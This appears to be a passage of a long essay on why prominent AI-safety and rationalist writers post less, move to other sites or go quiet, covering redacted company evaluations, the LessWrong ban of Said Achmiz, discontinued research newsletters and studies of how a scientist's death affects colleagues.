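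METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

MIRI made the same argument in 2018, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep useful information from competitors. Either motive could lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much each one mattered. They have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

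The agreement does have some safeguards. METR could share its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redaction rights evidently didn't prevent METR from publishing an unwelcome judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day under similar terms, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

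When researchers disclose that they have left evidence out of a report, readers are better off than if the omission were hidden. But they can't examine the evidence and argue about it, as readers of an ordinary forum post can. An evaluator with full access can replace some of that scrutiny, though only a few people can then notice a mistake.

### What companies still publish informally

Despite these restrictions, AI companies publish quite a lot of informal safety research. OpenAI's alignment team has a blog for it. Anthropic's interpretability team regularly posts early results and small findings on its own site, and has asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind's safety researchers post most of their informal work, including updates on interpretability, directly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some employees also keep personal blogs.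 In January 2026 a member of OpenAI's alignment team used one to discuss Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, and noted that the views were personal.

After OpenAI launched its blog, a LessWrong reader suggested that DeepMind set up something similar. A member of the DeepMind team saw little benefit for readers. The researcher thought the main purpose of a separate site was to attach the company's brand to research, which improves the company's reputation and can help the work reach more people. But branding has these effects whether the work is good or bad, so the researcher considered it a poor way to promote early results. The reader was persuaded and withdrew the suggestion.

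A company site can still reach a different audience. For one paper, DeepMind's researchers wrote a LessWrong post for specialists in the safety of very advanced AI and a separate article on the company's blog for machine-learning researchers with a more general interest. Companies can also publish the same post in both places. When a reader asked OpenAI to copy its blog posts to LessWrong, one of its safety researchers agreed at once.

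Copying posts to a forum lets readers question them. The first post on OpenAI's new blog described the company's research as finding ways to develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, including AI that could improve itself. Habryka was disappointed that a safety team would write this as though the decision had already been made. He had hoped the team would first investigate whether anyone could build such a system safely, and argue strongly against building it if no one could.

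The OpenAI researcher replied that nobody should build self-improving AI if it couldn't be done safely, and linked to an earlier company statement saying so. The researcher also defended the team's approach, arguing that safety staff could study whether one particular route to self-improving AI was going well, and that this was probably the best way to learn whether any route was safe. The researcher conceded that this was riskier than settling the question beforehand, but thought it more practical. Readers of a company page without comments would have seen neither the correction nor the explanation.

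### Whether safety staff should state their views

Habryka also suggested that members of the safety team had some responsibility to express their concerns publicly. In another forum discussion, a critic of AI companies took a firmer position and was uncomfortable with alignment researchers who believed the race to build superhuman AI was insane but could keep their jobs and appear on podcasts only if they never said so. Companies cite their alignment research as a reason to let them continue, so researchers who stay silent may make the situation look safer than they think it is. The critic called this "alignmentwashing" and thought it could be better to resign and publicly explain why.

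A Google DeepMind researcher thought this was a misunderstanding of how large companies work. Someone who made such a remark would probably lose permission to speak to the media, not their job. The company might fire them only if they repeatedly ignored instructions and damaged it on prominent podcasts. The press office protects the company's image, and its decisions reveal little about the executives and engineers whom safety researchers hope to influence. The researcher considered media appearances a small part of their own impact, compared with doing research and persuading colleagues to use safer methods.

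The critic accepted that a first warning might be just bureaucratic habit, and saw it as an opportunity for the researcher to explain why commenting on the danger of the company's own products differs from commenting on an unrelated political issue, then see whether senior managers agreed. If they did, other staff could speak more freely, and if they didn't, the researcher would have learned something important about the company. The critic wanted only a brief, friendly remark before or after a technical interview.

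They also disagreed about what would happen if every alignment researcher resigned. The critic expected policymakers to be alarmed. The DeepMind researcher thought the company could present other employees as alignment staff, because many people who train models already work on getting them to follow instructions or stop flattering users. Most of these people don't think much about very advanced AI and wouldn't leave. After a mass resignation, the company might lose the people most worried about the danger and still be able to claim it was working on the problem.

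Neither cited a written policy, and the DeepMind researcher said the likely penalties were a guess about how a cautious company would behave. If companies published their rules on public statements, staff would know what they were risking, and readers could judge whether a researcher's silence meant anything.

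## Why prominent writers stop or move elsewhere

Some well-known writers have gone quiet without any employer telling them to. In mid-2025 the pseudonymous user sunwillrise, in *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024), named 11 people who had left LessWrong or seldom wrote there any more, including Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, the essayist Gwern, and Duncan Sabien, who writes about how people reason and argue. sunwillrise thought discussion on the site had become stilted and, despite agreeing with most of what one harsh critic said, suspected that he had contributed a little.

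### Going quiet in one place

The people on the list had done quite different things.

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The writer publishes almost nothing anywhere | Luke Muehlhauser, apparently |
| Slowing | The writer stays but posts less | Wei Dai, who had not written a post in over a year but still commented |
| Moving | The writer publishes somewhere else | Gwern, on his own site |
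| Writing in private | The work goes into emails and internal documents | Turner, for part of his time at Google DeepMind |

One of the 11 had not left at all. sunwillrise had taken an April Fools' Day farewell for a real one.

A writer who seems to have almost stopped may be writing often elsewhere. Alexander, one of LessWrong's most prolific writers, left about one comment there every three months, by sunwillrise's estimate, while Gwern reckoned that he posted on his own newsletter every three days.

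A fair count of posts per year would cover every site an author uses, date each post by its first appearance and ignore copies. Turner's new site opened with 120 old LessWrong posts and three new ones, so counting them by the date they appeared there would make it look as if he wrote 123 posts in a day. His announcement gives no yearly figures, but each post on the site carries its original date, so anyone could work out whether he wrote more after the move. Gwern's output would be harder to count, because much of what he once posted on LessWrong now consists of tagged links.

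### Turner's departure and partial return

Turner, who posts as TurnTrout and whose team introduced activation addition, opened his own site in late 2024. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be on LessWrong because the forum and parts of its community fell short of his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He left most of the explanation for another time, but repeated a complaint that people's arguments relied on loose analogies, such as those between human evolution and AI training. To hold himself to the same standard, he offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy in his own recent posts with no mechanism to justify it.

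He didn't plan to allow comments on the new site, though readers could email him. In the LessWrong version, *Announcing turntrout.com, my new digital home*, he said he would keep copying his posts to the forum but, with a few exceptions, would not read or answer comments there.

Hostile comments could be part of what Turner meant by a lack of charity, but he named no commenter or incident. His reasons would fit a long disagreement about research just as well.

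Turner later made a partial return to LessWrong. His profile still has a note that he doesn't use the site much, but by September 2026 it showed about 20 recent posts and comments. In several of them he debated whether AI systems come to pursue reward for its own sake, and conceded that he had overlooked something important in 2022.

Earlier that year he had written a lot that outsiders couldn't see. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, and then from signing a Pentagon deal that placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He posted in an internal discussion channel, where one message got more than 125 heart reactions. He also emailed three chief executives, none of whom replied, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight rules. He resigned after Google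 signed the Pentagon deal.

Turner then published the story in several places at once. The LessWrong and Substack copies both direct readers to his own site, and the LessWrong copy has a preface about that community's tradition of defiance. Transformer ran his *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He evidently still wanted to reach LessWrong's readers when he had something urgent to say, even though he no longer treated the forum as his main place to publish.

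### What Gwern gained by leaving

Gwern replied to sunwillrise with the most detailed account any of the 11 gave. He wrote that no set of features could make LessWrong his main outlet again.

He once used the forum for things his own site now does better, such as annotated reading lists. The site also lets him design a page around its text. The page for one of his pieces turns dark at a key point and hides spoilers. The more he publishes there, the more reason he has to add to it, because he is building the site's reputation and wants everything in one place, partly so that AI models can find it.

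He had also lost interest in arguing. He got less out of it than when he started, and he had far more he wanted to write than in 2015. He said that being able to ban one especially tiresome user from his posts in the old days would have changed this only slightly.

Money matters more to some writers than to Gwern. He estimated Alexander's newsletter income at about $500,000 a year, or about $4,100 a post at 122 posts a year. Another reader concluded that Alexander would give up income by posting on LessWrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because a writer can publish a newsletter and also post on LessWrong, as Zvi Mowshowitz does.

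Gwern's remaining complaint was about subject matter. People on the old LessWrong would discuss a psychology study one day and an obscure Russian drug the next, and he thought they would have loved his 11 or so pages on the psychology of cats. He believed the site had to narrow as people came to expect powerful AI sooner. Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, replied that the team had worked to keep the site broad and that AI had become dominant because so many people arrived to discuss it. The 2022 count of posts by subject, in which other topics held steady, supports Ruby's account. But someone writing about cats still has to compete with all those AI posts for readers, and could reasonably feel that the site had narrowed.

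Gwern also sometimes kept his own AI writing off LessWrong. In October 2020 he set up a Reddit group for news about ever-larger AI models, because he didn't want to flood the forum with every relevant paper.

### New jobs

When a researcher stops writing publicly, a new job is an obvious explanation. Paul Christiano went to the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both joined Anthropic in 2025. Any of them might have less time to write, more confidential work or an employer who checks what staff publish. But we can't tell from the date of a job change which of these factors matters, if any.

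The date a writer joins a company can be a misleading clue to why they became warier of writing publicly. By his own account, Karnofsky grew warier years before he joined Anthropic, while he was running Open Philanthropy and could ask experts directly.

Carlsmith had an exceptional year in 2024, with six posts in the Best of LessWrong. Few people could have two years like that in a row, so his first year at Anthropic would probably fall short of 2024 even if the job had no effect. An average over several earlier years would be a fairer baseline.

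Muehlhauser had not been seriously active on LessWrong for seven years, possibly because he had moved into grant-making. Gwern, who had been on the site throughout, said he didn't know what had happened to Muehlhauser.

### How many would have left anyway

Ben Pace, one of LessWrong's moderators, thought sunwillrise's list might need no special explanation. Most people don't keep up a blog for ten years. Their circumstances change, and writing stops being one of their main hobbies. Pace guessed that most popular accounts on Twitter and Reddit weren't big a decade earlier either. People remember Alexander and the economist Tyler Cowen because they are exceptions who kept writing.

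Suppose a forum had 50 prominent writers in 2015 and each had a 15% chance of leaving in any year. The number left after ten years would be

50 × 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 10

About 40 would have gone even if the forum had not changed. With a 10% chance, about 33 would have. These rates are invented, and Pace offered no data, but they show why a list of 11 departures isn't evidence of a problem. To show one, sunwillrise would need to know how many writers the site started with and how fast similar sites lose theirs.

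sunwillrise accepted the point but thought it left a serious problem, because LessWrong had relied on attracting people who were already good and had done little to train their successors. Another reader suggested that some communities lose people at both ends. They don't teach beginners, and their most skilled members leave because they have better opportunities elsewhere.

Gwern seemed to regard the second kind of loss as healthy. He said he would be suspicious of anyone who wrote as much on LessWrong in 2025 as they had in 2015, and would wonder why they hadn't outgrown it. He worried instead about the shortage of good new writers, on LessWrong and everywhere else online. He suspected that social media had broken the usual progression from short comments to long ones, then to essays and finally to a personal site. He argued that people can write short messages on the chat service Discord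 for ten years without ever being led to write anything longer.

A reader suggested that some of the talent might have gone into video, citing Rational Animations, a YouTube channel with 385,000 subscribers. But the channel mostly adapts essays by other people.

### Too little response, or the wrong kind

Some people stop because nobody answers. One reader in sunwillrise's thread said that getting no response would be far more discouraging than disagreement, since a disputed post is at least part of a discussion. A writer on the EA Forum said it was extremely frustrating to see good work ignored, and that they knew many strong thinkers who had soon given up writing anywhere. Prominent authors seldom have this problem, so a lack of response may better explain why some people never become prominent than why established writers leave.

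Established writers complain more about the comments they do get. An anonymous EA Forum user with more than 2,500 karma reposted an essay by Sabien and said it explained why they had more or less stopped posting on both forums. Sabien argues that a critic who only asks questions can win every exchange without defending anything. Asking an author to define "annoying" takes a few seconds, but a good answer takes much longer. He compares such critics to Socrates and thinks a community needs one or two of them. But he thinks that if newcomers learn to admire them more than the people who build things, the builders will leave.

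The user who reposted the essay guessed that for every famous writer who leaves over this, between ten and more than 100 others leave without saying so, though nobody has counted them.

Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about what to do. One wanted authors to be able to switch off comments and receive important corrections privately. Another posted only on emotionally charged subjects, because the fear of criticism outweighed the reward of posting on anything else. This reader thought the forum was already kinder than most, since critics there often begin by thanking the author. Several central figures in effective altruism had told a frequent commenter that they hated posting there. The commenter regretted some of their own remarks, including one about a person's accent.

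People in these arguments often mean different things by nitpicking. A LessWrong commenter gave two examples. In the first, a reader points out that a mathematician's sum should start from 1, not 0, which is useful even though the proof still works. In the second, someone says they need to fill their car with gas, and a listener annoyingly objects that only the tank should be filled. Zack Davis, a long-standing LessWrong author, replied that many authors who complain about the second kind of comment don't want criticism and pass off real mistakes as trivial ones.

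Writers on the EA Forum make these complaints too, even though its users value politeness more than LessWrong's do. So no single LessWrong user can be responsible for the whole problem, but LessWrong's moderators did conclude that one user was doing a great deal of harm.

### The case for banning Said Achmiz

In August 2025, Habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* announced a three-year ban of Achmiz from LessWrong. Achmiz had commented on the site since its early days and helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to it. Habryka wrote that few people had done as much to shape LessWrong's culture, and that many users credited Achmiz with keeping it from sliding into empty mutual praise. But in almost every one of the previous seven years, Habryka had spent about 100 hours trying to change how Achmiz commented.

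According to Habryka, a typical exchange began with a short question or remark from Achmiz that would make an author look negligent if they ignored it. The author wrote a long answer, Achmiz found it inadequate, and the author tried again. If anyone asked what standard the author had failed to meet, Achmiz denied that he was judging anybody. Eventually the author gave up, feeling that much of LessWrong disliked them, and perhaps never posted again.

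Habryka guessed that an acceptable answer usually takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that ratio, if a critic spends 40 minutes writing four comments, the author spends three hours and 20 minutes answering them. The critic can also stop replying at any time without embarrassment.

Authors could ignore the questions, but Habryka thought this seldom worked, because readers might take silence to mean that the author had no answer. Few people vote on comments deep in a thread, so a handful of users with strong votes could make Achmiz's position look like the site's consensus.

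The moderators had tried milder measures. They asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him replies. They encouraged authors to ban him from their own posts, and he then criticised authors who did. In 2023 they limited him to three comments a week on each post for three months. Habryka says his behaviour improved for a while and then returned to the old pattern. Four of the disputes about him produced threads of roughly 32,000 to 64,000 words each, or 192,000 in all.

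### Did he drive authors away?

A footnote to the announcement added that many top authors had named Achmiz as a top reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. Others can check this claim, unlike most of Habryka's case, by asking those authors.

Soon after the ban, a LessWrong user searched the announcement and its comments for top authors who had left because of Achmiz. The user knew of only one, Sabien, and set him aside because Habryka had said that Sabien's quarrel with Achmiz played no substantial part in the decision. Zack M. Davis (2026) later searched more thoroughly in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Davis is a friend of Achmiz and wrote to oppose the ban, but he quotes the evidence on both sides.

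In June 2025 Habryka gave Achmiz several names, including Alexander and Jacob Falkovich, another well-known LessWrong author. When Zack Davis asked Alexander about it, Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience of him. Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz around 2019. Asked again in May 2026, Alexander said he didn't remember the conversation but basically trusted Habryka.

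Falkovich had written in 2018 that he used to find Achmiz disagreeable, but that his feelings had "flipped entirely to become positive" when he learned that Achmiz was blunt on purpose. Habryka thought this complicated the case, and that his own conversation with Falkovich might have come first. Both examples could have been accurate once, but neither supports the claim that Achmiz was keeping these authors away in 2025.

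The same thing happened with Benjamin Hoffman, who argued with Achmiz at length in 2018 and later mostly stopped using the site. Habryka guessed that Achmiz had played a significant part. In *Three missing cakes or one turbulent critic*, Hoffman (2025) denied that this was a major reason. He blamed the low value of the comments he got and the moderators, particularly their handling of a conflict between him and Sabien. He wrote that the exchange with Achmiz might have been what finally made him go, but only because he was already close to leaving.

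Hoffman called the ban stupid, though he also called Achmiz annoying, insulting and quick to take offence, and thought Achmiz's comment had distracted attention from a better one by somebody else. Habryka stood by his guess.

Here is what nine writers have said for themselves, mostly as Zack Davis collected it.

| Writer | View of Achmiz | Did he make them leave or hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Strongly negative | Yes, he withheld at least one post |
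| Elizabeth van Nostrand | It would be good if he left | Not stated |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Sneering and unpleasant | Not stated |
| DirectedEvolution | Made the site worse, but opposed sitewide bans for causing discomfort | Not stated |
| Lukas Gloor | Off-putting in 2023, but had liked several comments by 2024 | Not stated |
| Benjamin Hoffman | Annoying | Possibly the trigger, not a main reason |
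| Jacob Falkovich | Negative at first, then positive | No sign of it |
| Scott Alexander | No direct opinion | No sign of it |
| Gwern | Works with him on his site | No |

These statements are good evidence that several productive authors disliked Achmiz's comments, but weak evidence that he drove many of them away. Zack Davis considers Sabien the only unambiguous case. Habryka later said he would have imposed the ban even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis replied that it matters whether prominent authors complained, because they should have been complaining if the comments were as damaging as Habryka believed.

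Zack Davis also thought a milder remedy already existed. Eight authors had banned Achmiz from their posts, and the software enforced those bans without his cooperation. The moderators objected that Achmiz went on criticising those authors elsewhere on the site. Davis found those comments reasonable, because someone who can no longer reply in a discussion may want others to know why. He also quoted a 2023 comment in which Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore anything of his that they thought unproductive. That comment makes Habryka's account of a demand for replies seem too simple, although an author who had never seen it would feel the same pressure to reply.

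The LessWrong user who had looked for such authors soon after the ban suggested settling the matter by listing those who left because of Achmiz, quoting them saying so, and checking whether their combined karma exceeded his 17,000. The result would depend almost entirely on which authors were included. Sabien's karma of about 14,000 would not be enough alone. Van Nostrand's 22,800 would be, but Van Nostrand wanted Achmiz gone, which isn't the same as leaving because of him. Karma also reflects past work, not the future posts a forum loses when an author leaves.

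### Why departed authors are hard to sample

People who have left a forum are the least likely to read a thread about why people leave. We would expect one clear public statement if ten authors left because of hostile comments and a tenth of them said so, or if 50 left and one in 50 did. The shortage of examples counts against the claim that many top authors complained, but it is little evidence about lesser-known writers.

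People who announce that they are leaving are not typical either. Habryka asked anyone leaving over the ban to do so loudly, and one frequent commenter said they would close their account in protest. An author who leaves because they are discouraged has no similar reason to say so, and may not want another argument with the person they are avoiding.

People who never started writing are harder still to find. In the comments on the ban, a former reader remembered being afraid of Achmiz and said he was about an eighth of their reason for drifting away, with most of the rest being the effort of learning the site's concepts. Even this reader commented because someone from Sabien's online circle had encouraged them to tell the story.

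The people collecting testimony also had a stake in it. Habryka was defending a decision, and his reports of private conversations relied on memory. When Zack Davis wrote to Hoffman, he called the proposed ban terrible and said Hoffman's public support would help. Hoffman resisted this pressure, but others might not have.

A neutral researcher could do better by surveying everyone who had written, say, ten front-page posts and then published nothing on LessWrong for two years. The researcher should first ask an open question about why they stopped, without naming anyone, and then ask where they write now. LessWrong could also check its records to see whether authors were slower to post again after a critical comment from Achmiz than after one from somebody else. Achmiz didn't choose posts at random, so LessWrong would have to compare posts of similar length, subject and karma.

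The ban offers another test, because writers who had stayed away to avoid him could now return. The test is whether the writers he had argued with most came back after August 2025 at a higher rate than similar writers he had left alone. The site's total output can't be used for this, because the Inkhaven residency inflated it that November.

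## What is lost when a prominent writer stops

When a writer leaves a forum, the forum loses their future posts. Many writers also comment on other people's work, summarise new research or argue with each other in public, and readers may lose much of this too, even if the writer still publishes elsewhere.

| Part of a writer's work | If the writer stops | If the writer only changes site | Example |
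|---|---|---|---|
| New posts | Lost | Kept, though some readers don't follow | Turner's copies of his own posts on LessWrong |
| Comments on other people's work | Lost | Mostly lost | Gwern's rebuttal of a Yudkowsky FAQ |
| Summaries of the field | Lost unless someone takes over | Kept | Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* |
| Shared reference points | Old ones last, but no new ones appear | Kept | Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" |
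| Visible disagreement | Lost | Partly lost | Gwern's arguments with Said Achmiz |
| The archive | Usually kept | Kept if old links still work | Slate Star Codex in 2020 |

When a writer moves to another site, the greatest loss is the comments they would have written on other people's posts. sunwillrise considered Gwern's rebuttal of Yudkowsky's FAQ on technological unemployment one of the best comments ever written on LessWrong. Gwern could publish a similar rebuttal on his own site, but many readers of the FAQ would never see it.

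Disagreements can also move to places where other people don't see them and so can't learn from them. Gwern said that he and Achmiz do all their arguing on IRC, an old system for live text chat. Even the participants may lose track of such arguments. Gwern has sometimes struggled to find old IRC conversations that he remembered fairly clearly.

A writer who keeps changing platforms leaves a scattered record. Gwern traced Yudkowsky's path from LessWrong to Arbital (a site for explaining technical ideas), then to Facebook, a fiction forum and Twitter. A newcomer who wanted to follow how Yudkowsky's views developed would have to know about all five and search each one.

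The shared reference points a writer creates last longest. "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, describes how competition can push everyone into giving up things they value, and people still use "Moloch" as shorthand for the problem. They would go on using it if Alexander never wrote again, but they would miss out on other ideas he might have named. That loss can't be measured, because the essays would not exist.

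### The summaries that ended in 2022

Two of the main guides to AI safety research ended in the summer of 2022, a few months after AI posts on LessWrong began to multiply. This left readers with less help choosing what to read as the amount of material grew.

Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. According to the EA Forum's entry on the newsletter, it summarised new research each week, with opinions, and had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022. Shah wrote most of it himself. In issue 172, he apologised for a long gap and said he had been very busy. The podcast version listed by MyPodcastData ends with issue 173, from 21 July 2022, and he seems to have stopped without announcing it.

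Larks, a pseudonymous EA Forum user, reviewed the work of AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. The reviews compared what each organisation had produced with its budget, to help donors decide where to give. In *Larks's Quick takes* (August 2022), he announced that he would not write another. He lacked time and had conflicts of interest, and he also thought the reviews had become less useful to small donors. He argued that if a large funder already supported an organisation, a small gift would mostly replace the funder's money. If large funders had turned the organisation down, a donor who disagreed with them was probably wrong, and if they had never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help either.

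People other than donors also used the reviews. *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* responds to one of them, and its readers discussed whether writing about strategy teaches people as much as technical work does. Larks later wrote that he had never been sure how many people he was helping. The reviews got a lot of karma, but so did posts that took far less effort. A reader then offered to commission reviews for 2022 and 2023, so at least one person hadn't found a good enough replacement.

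Other people have covered parts of the same ground. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists Larks's reviews among its predecessors and gives each research team's aims, methods and approximate size. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* catalogued the field's output for 2023, and similar surveys have followed. The 2023 review's entry on experiments with current frontier models names researchers and their papers, but has question marks for the number of staff and the published criticisms. The review is a good overview of the field, but a donor couldn't use that entry to judge whether the work was worth the money.

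In Corm's 2026 survey, Claude sorted thousands of papers, more than Larks or Shah could have read. Software can do much of the work of finding and sorting papers, but it doesn't fully replace Shah's opinions, which subscribers could weigh against several years of his earlier ones.

The Center for AI Safety (2026) still sends out a newsletter, but it is for people with no technical background. One issue covered a papal encyclical on AI and the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Readers who relied on Shah to explain new training methods would find little similar material there.

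MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) ended a gap that had also begun in July 2022. An organisation can hand a neglected newsletter to another employee, whereas Shah and Larks each depended on their own spare time. But MIRI had turned from research to policy and public communication during the gap, so subscribers who had signed up for the research received a rather different publication.

### Slate Star Codex and its readers

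In June 2020 Scott Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, because a *New York Times* reporter planned to publish his full name. Links to his essays then led to a notice about the deletion. He later restored the essays, and in January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, on Substack.

One author took down hundreds of essays that other writers had linked to for years. For a while, readers had to rely on copies others had saved, such as those in the Internet Archive. A forum that keeps its own copies reduces the risk of such a loss, though its owners can also take pages down.

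Some of the discussion on Slate Star Codex was never restored. Alexander had deleted the comments on "You Are Still Crying Wolf", a 2016 essay about Donald Trump, because they were hostile. They were missing when an anonymous reader set out to study how the blogs' comments had changed.

That study, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), covers 2,460 posts since 2013 and about 1.8 million comments from more than 24,000 people, about 40% of whom had commented only once. The number of comments per post rose steeply in 2014 and 2015, peaked in April 2016, then fell to between 400 and 600, where it stayed for about three years. On Astral Codex Ten, the number of comments per post started lower, at 300 to 400, and returned to at least the old level by 2024.

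The reviewer also tried to measure quality, with mixed results. Chains of replies were longest in 2025, but the share of comments that got no reply was lowest in 2016 and had been rising since. Comments were longest in 2017. The average rudeness score, as rated by software, was about 4% in 2013 and 1% in 2021, then began to rise. By a combined score, quality was best from roughly 2016 to 2018 and slightly above average in 2025.

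These measures are rough. The reviewer estimated how freely people discussed sensitive subjects by counting words from a list, but the search for "trans" also matched "transport" and "transparent". Long comments also aren't necessarily good.

The reviewer considered three explanations for the fall after April 2016. He or she doubted that the essays had got worse, because many of Alexander's most admired pieces date from 2014, two years before the peak, and he wrote others in 2016 and 2017. It seemed more plausible that the cause was Alexander's decision to post open threads, in which readers discuss whatever they like, twice a week instead of once a fortnight.

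Suppose readers write 14,000 comments a month. With 12 essays and 2 open threads, the average is 1,000 comments per post. If the number of open threads rises to 9, the average falls to about 667, even though nobody has left.

The last explanation was Trump's rise. By January 2017, 11% of comments mentioned Trump, and the reviewer thought this crowded out subjects that regular commenters had learned to discuss well. The reviewer favoured an explanation that combined politics with the extra threads.

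Several readers thought the threads alone could explain the change and suggested repeating the analysis without them. The reviewer reported that the pattern stayed the same, though with more noise. So the fall wasn't just an effect of averaging in more threads, but the threads could still have caused it by drawing people away from the essays. Another reader pointed out that nobody who was there in 2016 seemed to remember a decline, whereas everyone had noticed one in 2021.

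The 2021 decline is more relevant because it came after Alexander had been away for about seven months. Commenting took roughly three years to recover. The economist David Friedman, who had commented often on the old blog, said he found fewer interesting arguments on the new one and spent more time on another forum.

However, other things changed besides the break. Readers complained that comments on Substack loaded slowly, especially on phones. One thought the newspaper dispute had attracted people who mainly wanted to argue about politics. The pandemic had also changed how much time people spent online. The study can't separate these causes, but it shows that a group of commenters may take years to re-form around a writer who has moved.

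The reviewer speculated that Alexander's essays mattered to commenters mainly because they attracted the right people, who then talked to each other however often he posted. If so, a forum may seem healthy for some time after a prominent writer leaves, because the readers that writer attracted are still there. It would decline later, as those readers drift away and fewer people replace them.

### Scientists who died in mid-career

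Comparing a forum in the years before and after a prominent writer leaves is not enough to measure the effect of the departure, because the writer may have left when the forum was already declining. Economists have avoided this problem in science by studying researchers who died while still active, because a sudden death is very unlikely to be a response to the state of the researcher's field.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors and matched nearly all of them with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who were still alive. In simplified form,

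effect = (change in output among the dead scientists' coauthors) − (change among the matched coauthors)

The coauthors' output, weighted by how often other researchers cite the journals, fell by 5 to 8%. The decline became clear after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. Some of it came from papers that the coauthors could no longer write with the star, but their output of other papers fell too.

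Coauthors who had worked on the most similar topics lost more than the rest, while those at the same institution lost no more than people elsewhere. The star's links to funding committees made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas. This makes the study more relevant to forums, whose members may live far apart. But people whose only link to the star was both being middle authors on the same papers had no net loss. Most of a blogger's readers are probably closer to this group than to regular collaborators.

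Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, asked whether the effect of a scientist's death on coauthors depends on how helpful the scientist had been. He compared the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died with those of 149 similar immunologists who had not. He measured helpfulness by how often other researchers thanked a scientist in a leading immunology journal, and productivity by citations and papers.

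| Scientist who died | Number | Quality of coauthors' output, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|
| Very productive and very helpful | 35 | 16% lower |
| Very helpful, average productivity | 28 | 14% lower |
| Very productive, average helpfulness | 17 | No clear difference |
| Average on both | 69 | Comparison group |

Coauthors of the helpful scientists differed from the comparison group in the quality of their papers, but they did not cut the number they wrote by more. The effect on quality was largest for scientists whom colleagues had thanked for criticism and advice, with no clear effect for those thanked for technical assistance.

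A good commenter provides criticism and advice, and comments are the part of a writer's work that a forum is most likely to lose when the writer moves to another site but keeps writing. Oettl's results suggest that this loss could be more serious than it looks. Losing someone with few famous posts but many useful comments might hurt a forum more than losing a celebrated essayist who seldom answered anyone.

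This evidence calls for some caution. Researchers may thank powerful colleagues out of deference. Only 17 of the scientists were productive without being especially helpful, and some of the deaths may have been expected. Oettl also cites Fabian Waldinger's study of Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists, which found no effect on the output of colleagues in the same department. In one way that case is closer to a writer changing sites, since many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad.

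A writer's departure might even help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6% more.

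Before the deaths, collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers. Weighting the two changes by each group's share gives

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to their direct estimate of a 5.2% overall rise, which was too imprecise to rule out no change. The collaborators' loss was large, but there were so many other researchers that a modest rise in those researchers' output could offset it.

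Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and they mostly didn't build on the star's work. The effect was concentrated in subfields whose star had been especially accomplished. Very few of the stars had held formal power over rivals. Only three had recently sat on funding committees, and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure.

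Something similar might happen on a forum, where a famous author's view can make a question seem settled. But a writer who stops posting is still alive and could return to answer a challenger. The prospect of a reply might discourage some newcomers, and it could also make their work better.

None of these studies applies directly to writers who leave by choice. People often leave when they are running out of things to say or find something better to do, so their past output exaggerates what they would have written had they stayed. They can still advise former colleagues by email and publish elsewhere. Blog posts also need no laboratory or grant, so newcomers might fill a gap faster than they do in medicine. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their 2019 results even to other sciences, where researchers collaborate in different ways. The percentages come from the life sciences, but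 the studies still give good reason to expect both losses among close colleagues and openings for newcomers.

### Estimating the loss from one writer

An estimate of the loss should leave out whatever other people would have written anyway and whatever the writer goes on to achieve in private. One way to do this is

net loss = (1 − *r*) × *P* + (1 − *q*) × *C* − *W*

where *P* is the value of the posts that readers lose each year and *C* is the value of the comments they lose. Other people make up a share *r* of the posts' value and a share *q* of the comments' value. *W* is the extra value of whatever the writer does instead.

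A hypothetical writer publishes 12 posts a year that save readers 1,200 hours in total, and writes comments that save other authors 400 hours. The example assumes that if the writer stopped, other people would replace half the value of the posts and a quarter of the value of the comments. The writer stops publishing and takes a job inside a company, advising researchers and saving them 500 hours a year.

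- The unreplaced posts were worth 0.5 × 1,200 = 600 hours.
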